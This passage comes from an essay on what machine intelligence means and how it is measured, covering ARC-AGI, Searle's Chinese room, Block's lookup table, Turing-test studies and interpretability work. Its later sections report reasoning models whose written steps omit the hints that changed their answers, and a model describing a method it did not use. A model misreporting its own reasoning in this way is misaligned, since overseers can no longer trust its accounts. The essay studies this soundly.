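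Even a perfect score leaves part of Chollet's definition untested. Counting actions in a new game doesn't measure what the player learned beforehand, and a large language model has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The count also leaves out computing costs, which were about $19,000 for GPT-6 Astra's best run. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that have attempted these tests, found that some with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. GPT-6 Astra learns new games in fewer moves than most people, but this doesn't show that it learns from less experience overall.

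Another criticism is that the tests measure skill at one type of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of the whole approach, and one of the 2026 results gives it some support. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard after training from scratch, though nobody would expect such a model to write a contract or plan a holiday.

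Chollet's definition doesn't mention human thought, but the tests still use people as the standard. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is the yardstick reading again, with human learning in place of human performance. A machine could meet the standard by a method quite unlike ours. ARC Prize designs each version of the tests to measure the remaining gap between machines and this standard, and is preparing a fourth, about inventing new ideas.

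### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, define intelligence by the work it does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but all turn some other kind of energy into motion. Similarly, they consider something intelligent if it does the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome. They warn readers not to take "artificial intelligence" to mean "artificial human-ishness".

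The stock market predicts without a brain. Today's price for a company's shares predicts tomorrow's fairly well, because anyone who could reliably make a better prediction would get rich by trading, and their trades would move the price. The chess program Stockfish steers the game to a win, whatever a human opponent tries.

Yudkowsky and Soares think there is essentially one right way to grade predictions. Suppose the sky is blue on eight days out of ten and grey on the others, and a forecaster's score each day is the probability she gave to the colour that appeared. If she honestly says 80 per cent blue and 20 per cent grey, she averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the grey days.) If she claims to be certain of blue, she averages 0.8, so this rule encourages her to exaggerate.

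Rewarding her with the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened removes the incentive to exaggerate. An honest forecast of 80 per cent now scores −0.50 on average, 90 per cent scores −0.54, and certainty brings an infinite penalty the first time the sky is grey. Other rules also encourage honesty, but the logarithm also gives the same total score whether we ask about the sky's colour and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. As forecasters improve under such a rule, their forecasts should become more alike, since they are all forecasting the same world.

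Unlike prediction, steering can be judged only if we know where someone wants to go. If Alice likes pepperoni on her pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a success only for Bob. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilful and want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no destination is correct in the way that a forecast can be.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition merges understanding with acting and so "builds their conclusion into their premise". If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system will by definition try to shape the world. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it.

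The examples show that prediction and steering can occur separately. Yudkowsky and Soares say this too, and the stock market is one of their own examples. If we use "intelligent" only for things that do both, Google Maps doesn't qualify, and the definition doesn't imply that it steers. The objection would succeed against someone who called a system intelligent because it predicted well and then inferred from the word alone that it must have aims.

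Yudkowsky and Soares give an argument for connecting prediction with steering that doesn't depend on the definition. They say that predicting something difficult often requires action. A physicist may need to design an experiment, discover halfway through that the magnets are too weak, and get stronger ones. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. The argument is plausible for scientific research but less so for forecasting the colour of the sky from a webcam, so how much steering a good predictor needs probably depends on what it has to predict.

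Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, puts even more weight on prediction. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, summarises his view as holding that intelligence is prediction, whatever physical material does it, and that it is continuous from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. Some neuroscientists have long held that the brain evolved to predict the future, and Penguin Random House's description of his book *What Is Intelligence?* says he extends this idea to life itself.

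Agüera y Arcas's main evidence from computing is LaMDA, a Google language model from 2021. In an extract from *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he recalls that nobody expected a very good predictor of the next word to turn out to be "a real AI", but that this seemed to be what had happened. It is less surprising given what the task can involve. A model needs a fact to predict the word after "The capital of Peru is", and it needs to do the sum, or to have seen the answer, to predict what comes after "34957 + 70764 =".

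This shows that training a system to predict can give it many other abilities, but not that intelligence is nothing but prediction. If Alice could foresee every consequence of every order but always chose the pineapple pizza she hates, we would think something was wrong with her intelligence, or at least with how she used it. Agüera y Arcas could count choosing as predicting one's own next action, but then "prediction" covers nearly everything an organism does. Johnston worried that her own broad definition became too thin to be useful, and applying "prediction" to self-replicating molecules raises the same worry.

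### What is the goal of general intelligence?

All these definitions treat intelligence, at least in part, as success at something. Crane (2024), in *What can philosophy tell us?*, a talk in Vienna, used this to argue against the idea of artificial general intelligence. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machines have succeeded at Go, face recognition and responding to prompts, and each of these has a goal.
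2. Without a goal there is no such thing as succeeding or failing, so nobody could train a machine or tell it when it had failed.
3. To build general intelligence, we would therefore need to know the goal of general intelligence.
4. Nobody in AI has any idea what that is.

Crane suggests that the question may be a bad one rather than a deep one. He quotes Chollet, who wrote in 2017 that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, we can understand it only "with respect to a specific problem".

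The third step is the weak one. General intelligence doesn't need a goal of its own beyond the goals of particular tasks. Looking for one is like the mistake in Ryle's well-known example, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is, as if it were another building. In Legg and Hutter's formula, each environment has its own rewards, and an agent's general intelligence is how well it does across all the environments. Chollet's 2019 definition also concerns a range of tasks. So Crane is probably right that his question is a bad one, but this doesn't make general intelligence a bad idea.

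Language models also complicate the second step. Engineers trained LaMDA with a single goal, predicting the next word, and it became able to do many things that nobody had set as goals. We need a goal to judge whether it has translated a letter successfully, but we can set that goal after training.

Crane could answer that a range of goals isn't enough, because someone still has to decide which goals to include and how much each one counts. The example with agents A and B supports this. A definition could avoid this difficulty by counting one agent as more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A third agent that earned 0.9 in all three environments would beat both A and B, whatever the weights.

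However, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can beat another in this way over all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, then for either one there is an environment that leads both to the point where they first differ, then rewards that agent forever and gives the other nothing. Even a brilliant agent therefore does worse than a poor one in some environments.

We can make such comparisons only after narrowing the range of environments, and in practice we choose the ones that matter to us. Most people care whether a machine can design a drug or win a lawsuit, and very few care how it would do in a world that punishes every action. The measurement of intelligence therefore depends on human interests, but it doesn't have to refer to human thinking. Once we decide to measure success at designing drugs, which system designs better ones is a matter of fact, and that system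 may work in a way that no chemist would recognise.

### Who chooses the problem?

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent never chooses its final goal. The environment sets the rewards and the agent tries to collect them. Legg and Hutter explain that if the agent fully controlled its rewards, the framework would become meaningless, because the perfect agent could always give itself the maximum reward. They compare this to a person taking drugs. The choice of goal also affects what counts as most intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that if we measured success by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

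ARC-AGI-3 requires slightly more of machines, because the player has to find out what counts as winning. But the game's designers still chose that goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

The same is largely true of some impressive recent work in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had judged it worth proving. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team describes the past year as one in which AI could work through open problems once someone had formalised them. Stating a problem precisely and recognising that it is worth solving can take as much intelligence as solving it.

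Agents do have to choose smaller problems for themselves, as the physicist does when she needs stronger magnets, and a machine pursuing a distant reward would have to do the same. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent scores higher when this leads to more reward, but not for asking whether the reward is worth having. People sometimes decide that it isn't, and give up a career or a feud. We often consider that decision very intelligent, but it would lower their score. The formula measures instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a goal, whatever the goal is.

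## Must a machine understand what it says in order to be intelligent?

An agent could score highly on Legg and Hutter's formula without understanding what it did. On the requirement reading, which holds that nothing is intelligent unless it thinks as we do, such an agent would only seem intelligent. Two thought experiments from the early 1980s support this view. Each describes something that gives all the right answers but, according to the thought experiment's inventor, still lacks what matters.

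### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a story like the ones they used, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether the man ate the hamburger, but a program could answer that he didn't, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

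In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) tested this claim by imagining himself doing the computer's work. He can't read Chinese, and he is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him two more batches, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and handing others back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories. Searle concludes that a computer running the program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks when he handles the Chinese.

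Researchers at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Philosophers call this the systems reply. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

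This answer is weaker than it looks, because the man's ignorance doesn't settle what a part of him might understand. A committee can fail to understand a contract that one of its members understands. Searle considered this possibility too, with one subsystem in the man for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows about the symbols, and Searle's opponents were asking whether the system he runs knows more than he does. Searle accused them of just insisting that it must. He was right that good answers don't prove it, but his example doesn't disprove it.

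The example also relies on our intuitions about something no person could do. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, does roughly 800 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or piece of a word. At one calculation a second, Searle would need about 25,000 years to produce the first word or piece of a word. His slowness wouldn't mean that he understood Chinese, but it should make us less sure that we can picture the process.

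Searle did not deny that machines can think. He regarded the brain as a machine that does, and he allowed that we might build another with the same causal powers. What he denied was that running the right program could ever be enough by itself. He was also writing about understanding rather than intelligence. Even if he is right, the room still gives the correct answer about the hamburger, and on the yardstick reading that is what counts. (In 2014 Searle used a similar argument against Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence.)

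### A reply for every conversation

A year after Searle's paper, the philosopher Ned Block made an argument about intelligence itself in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a very large and clever team listing every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The interrogator types a third, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three, and so on. Even if the interrogator invents a word and asks the machine to use it, the list includes a conversation that begins that way.

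The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything, so anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to do that must call it intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius, but the grandmasters are playing each other.

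Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. This is a weaker claim than the requirement reading. He also imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". So a machine's inner workings can disqualify it, but they don't have to resemble ours for it to be intelligent. Block admits he can't say much about what they do need, beyond a certain "richness" that may have something to do with general principles for learning and solving problems.

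He uses "intelligence" to mean something like having thought or reason, not a quality that some people have more of than others. His argument therefore shows that a machine could in principle converse perfectly without thinking, but it doesn't show that such a machine would perform any worse. Chess programs already play endings with seven pieces or fewer perfectly by using stored tables.

A table for conversation would need far more entries than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each remark would reduce this to (10^15)^50, or 10^750, if the interrogator types half the sentences. *GAZP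 vs. GLUT* gives a figure for a much smaller table, with twenty remarks of ten words each and a vocabulary of 850 words. It would still need 850^200 entries, or about 7.6 × 10^585.

By Block's figures, a machine that could store a complete reply on every atom in the universe would have room for the 10^75 replies needed for five questions, but not for the 10^90 needed for six. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes a more careful calculation, based on how much information space and time can hold and carry. By that calculation, a memorising machine could pass a Turing test of at most a few seconds.

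Block doesn't think this matters, because he is attacking a definition. If "intelligent" meant "able to reply sensibly", an unintelligent machine that always replied sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. We can describe Block's machine without contradicting ourselves, so the definition is wrong even if nobody could build the machine. Tim Maudlin makes the same point at Daily Nous, and adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs needn't be larger than the visible universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what he and his opponents disagree about.

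The table's impossibility matters when we judge a real machine. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a table has to grow with every question it can answer, while a program that works out its answers can stay the same size. If we know how big a program is, enough correct answers will rule out a table. The large Llama model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each one held a complete reply, the model could answer fewer than one in 2,000 of Block's 10^15 possible opening remarks. It must be doing something other than looking up whole replies, though that could still fall well short of understanding. Block suggested that a limited set of stored conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well as most people.

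Other critics object to the way Block uses the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, not its inner processes. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires that the table not come from thinking beings who act out the responses, which excludes Block's programmers. Block allows that the stored conversations could in principle come into existence by themselves. But then nobody would have thought of the pun, and he could no longer explain the machine's lack of intelligence by crediting someone else. We would have to rely on the intuition that looking something up isn't thinking. That intuition seems sound to me for a table, but it gives little guidance about a machine that works out its replies.

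### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Machines can now pass for people in short conversations. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. They analysed 1,023 rounds, with a median length of eight messages. If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they should choose the machine about half the time.

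The researchers told some models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them only some background about the game and recent news. They told others to also adopt the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who is interested in internet culture, usually replies in fewer than five words and lacks "expansive world knowledge". For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without the persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that looks for key words and gives stock responses. In one of Block's examples, a user types "My father is afraid of everybody" and ELIZA asks what else comes to mind when the user thinks of their father.

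| System | Persona | Chosen as human by students | Chosen as human by Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real human in nearly three games out of four with the persona, and about half as often without it. The persona didn't make GPT-4.5 better at reasoning, and it required the model to hide much of what it knew, so greater intelligence can hardly explain the higher win rate. Turing had expected that a machine would need to hide its accuracy in this way.

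ELIZA's result also suggests this. The program did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, partly because some interrogators thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Interrogators who decided a witness was human because it didn't know something were unusually likely to be right.

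Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a system seems, not how intelligent it is. But they don't think GPT-4.5 won by style alone, because it had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is reasonable, since slang won't help a machine that can't follow the conversation. A game of about four minutes is also far too long for any machine to play from memorised replies. The result is good evidence that GPT-4.5 wasn't using a table like Block's, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4.5 understood what it said.

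### Judging machines as we judge people

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that language models already have general intelligence. AGI is usually defined as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They take this to require breadth, meaning abilities in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those fields. They decide how much of each is enough by looking at people, whom everyone accepts as clear cases of general intelligence.

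Chen and colleagues mainly argue that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines the same way. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two.

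Searle had heard a similar argument at Yale. He answered that the question was what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. His reply works against the view that understanding is just producing the right behaviour. But Chen and colleagues can agree that understanding is something more, and still ask why behaviour should be good evidence of it in a person and not in a machine.

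Some critics say general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, objects that Hawking did have a body, and that people who insist on a body usually care about feedback from the world rather than limbs. If feedback is what matters, a machine can get some of it without a body. A coding agent adapts to its environment when it runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the bug.

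A machine may still miss what people never write down. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Brian Leiter notes that language models decide legal cases more like students than like judges. The models learn from written decisions, but unwritten reasons often decide an appeal. This is a gap in what the models know about judges, and a clever foreign lawyer with only the same documents might have it too.

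Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could answer questions accurately without ever speaking first. Conner objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. The oracle does show that answering well and acting unprompted are different abilities. It could even tell a visitor that his ambition wasn't worth pursuing without having any ambitions of its own. It is less clear whether it could do everything that people do by thinking, since much of our thinking starts with a problem that nobody has asked us to solve.

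Maudlin's main objection is that we know more about other people than how they behave. We can usually tell at a glance that the fruit in a shop grew on a plant. If we learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, we learn little about someone from a clever answer they might be reading off a phone. Maudlin thinks it is not biased to consider that engineers built a machine and that it never grew up or went to school.

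He is right that this is relevant evidence. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so we should expect it to sound like a person whether or not it understands anything. But imitation can account for a polite letter more easily than for gold-medal performance at an olympiad, where the problems are new.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if those are tasks that require intelligence. Chen and colleagues could avoid this by listing the tasks. Feser's second objection is harder to answer. A definition that an imitation could satisfy can't prove that a machine has real intelligence, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't found pyrite. The definition therefore does beg the question against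 someone who thinks that machines only imitate intelligence.

Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Mathematics and science result from this ability but don't constitute it. This definition nearly equates intelligence with the ability to think. Following Searle, he argues that computers lack intelligence because they respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic. We don't need to weigh evidence to decide whether the conjurers Penn and Teller have supernatural powers, because we know what sort of methods they use.

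The comparison assumes what Feser needs to show, that no method a computer uses could amount to reasoning. The results also differ, since a conjurer only appears to saw someone in half, while a computer that "imitates" addition well enough gives us the right sum. One of Feser's commenters observes that machines able to do every human job, or to invent a technology that wiped us out, would matter just as much if they only simulated intelligence.

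In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* article's argument to functionalism. Functionalists define mental states by what causes them and what they cause, including their effects on other inner states, so a functionalist needn't accept that good output is enough for intelligence. Someone could agree with Chen and colleagues that intelligence doesn't depend on biology and still deny that Block's table is intelligent.

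### What would each side accept as evidence?

In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies *Nature* published, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, and we have no explanation for it that could replace intelligence. But people designed language models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains what the models do without any appeal to understanding. On this view, to establish that a machine had general intelligence, we would need evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

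This standard seems impossible to meet, because every computer's behaviour can be fully explained by its mechanism. Presumably ours can too, yet if neuroscientists explained how the brain works, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. We also learn less than Vannacci suggests about how a model predicts text from knowing that engineers trained it to do so, just as we can't learn how an eye works from knowing that natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring. Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

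Feser would not accept any performance as proof that a machine understands. He thinks a model's mistakes can reveal that it doesn't, but he says that engineers who correct them have only made a more convincing simulation. This reverses Turing's view, in which success counted in a machine's favour and failure proved little. Some of Feser's commenters asked him to name something that computers will never do because they lack intelligence. The request is fair, because without an answer his view makes no difference to what we should expect from computers.

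Maudlin also doesn't accept output alone as sufficient evidence, but he would accept good reasons to think that a machine was doing something suitably similar to what we do. He finds it easier to credit a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Studies of how models compute are relevant to his objection in a way that more exam results aren't. One commenter at Leiter Reports argues that these studies are now more informative than the old complaint that models merely fill in gaps between examples.

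Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus ask for qualities that are easier to test. They want systems to be reliable, to cope with unfamiliar situations and to pursue goals on their own. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of another reply they published in *Nature*, they argue that high scores on standard tests don't show these qualities. They cite Legg and Hutter for the original idea of general intelligence, although Legg and Hutter's agents don't choose their final goals. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the new games of ARC-AGI-3 is some of the evidence they asked for that a system can cope with unfamiliar situations, though success in games with clear rules is weak evidence that it can cope with messy situations.

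They also describe a comparison of how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to sound confident. In medical studies, models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that still gets the right answer without the information it supposedly relies on must be getting it some other way. Researchers found this out by changing what they gave the models, without looking inside them.

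## Do today's AI systems reason the way people do?

To find out how a model reaches its answers, researchers can read the steps it writes down or trace some of its internal calculations. Their results suggest that AI systems often work differently from people, even when both give the same answer.

### Scratch paper

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does a large but fixed amount of calculation, picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. If you ask for 17 × 24 and want the answer immediately, the model has to work it out in the calculations for a token or two.

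A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. These steps become part of the text, so the model can use them when it generates the rest, much as a person uses scratch paper. Engineers often train such a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, adjusting it to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely this way.

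This training rewards correct answers, whether or not the steps leading to them are ones a person would take or accurately record what the model did.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One set of calculations estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and the model combined these results to get 95. The researchers found that it used neither a memorised addition table nor the method children learn at school.

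When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method, in which you add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations. But nobody had shown it how to do sums in its head, so it developed its own method during training.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left, yet nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them. Claude's mistake is still strange, because most people who add 36 and 59 know whether they carried a 1.

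Other examples look more like familiar reasoning. When Claude named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the researchers found an internal pattern for Texas, followed by one for Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". A stored reply to the whole question wouldn't have changed like this, so the experiment is better evidence against a table like Block's than another correct answer would be.

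The researchers also asked Claude to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, it had already formed an internal representation of the word "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit".

This method has serious limits. Anthropic acknowledges that it captures only a fraction of the model's calculations, even for short prompts, and that some of the patterns it finds may come from the tools rather than the model. In 2025, understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, while a reasoning model can write thousands of words about a single problem.

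### When the model has seen a hint

A model's written steps are much easier to read, but they don't always reflect how it reached its answer. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it working out the square root of 64 internally, as it had written. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation they could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that would lead there.

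A larger study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. One kind appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, and another supplied information that the model shouldn't have had. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question without a hint, but switches to C when a hint points to C. If its written reasoning gives a chemical argument for C and never mentions the hint, it has left out what changed the answer.

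Hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9 per cent, the highest. In an earlier test with the same kinds of hint, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are inexact because someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

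A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young thinks this shows that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it when they answer. But final answers usually leave out most of the reasoning because they are much shorter, and they may leave out the hint for the same reason.

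Hints may also make written reasoning look less reliable than it is on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and others which found that models can keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer. A model doesn't need any steps to copy C from a hint. Similarly, someone doing long division on paper needs the written steps, but someone who has seen the solution to a crossword clue can make up a justification afterwards.

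### Correct answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has studied whether models that solve a puzzle find the rule its designer had in mind. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which she wrote with Beger, Yi and other colleagues, used 480 puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. The puzzles resemble Chollet's coloured grids but are meant to be easy for people, and each depends on a basic concept such as inside and outside or above and below. The researchers asked three models for the finished grid and for the rule in words, then compared these rules with ones that people had written in an earlier study.

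The models received the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour, and could write computer programs to help them.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

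In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant described the rule that way. In a run without programs, Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties using the digits that stood for their colours, and remove the first two. This rule worked on all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The digits were arbitrary labels, so a rule that depends on them could fail if someone swapped the codes for red and blue.

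The comparison with people is less certain than the table suggests. About 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used an unintended rule in all of these cases, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, but they probably did in some of them. People also saw the grids as pictures, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts with rows of digits.

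We also can't be sure that a model used the rule it stated. The rule fitted the grid in more than 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, but an explanation invented afterwards could fit it too, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 was consistent with its answer of 95.

When the models saw pictures, their scores fell sharply and understated, rather than overstated, their capacity for abstraction. Even with programs, o3 produced only 29.2 per cent of the grids correctly, but it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. It had often found the right rule but failed to apply it correctly.

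*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) followed this up with 1,600 new puzzles and ten test grids for each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right on average, but every model solved all ten grids in less than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A person who has understood a simple rule should be able to apply it ten times, so this looks like a weakness. But a model with an independent 63 per cent chance on each grid would get all ten right only about 1 per cent of the time. The models' successes were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, as we would expect if they had found a dependable rule for some but not others.

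Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. Puzzles that involved moving objects tended to produce similar states, even when they looked different and had different rules. The same was true of puzzles about recolouring or removing objects. The models had formed general categories, but these mostly concerned what to do to an object, not concepts like inside and outside that the designers had used to sort the puzzles. (These were freely available models, much smaller than the leading ones.)

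Mitchell has since described AI as "alien intelligence". According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an August interview with Mitchell, this means AI uses non-human cognitive mechanisms. Mitchell wants researchers to adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, and offers six principles for doing so.

Mitchell uses Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, as a warning. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, but he was watching for small movements that his questioners made without realising it, and he failed when they didn't know the answer. More tests by questioners who knew the answers would never have revealed this.

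### The Tower of Hanoi

A much more public argument about how models reason began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one.

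To move eight disks, you first move the top seven to the spare peg, then the largest disk, then the seven back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. So n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini could solve small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost nothing beyond about eight disks. Near the size at which they failed, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the method and asking them only to carry it out didn't help. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but went wrong before its fiftieth move with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities for problems of this kind.

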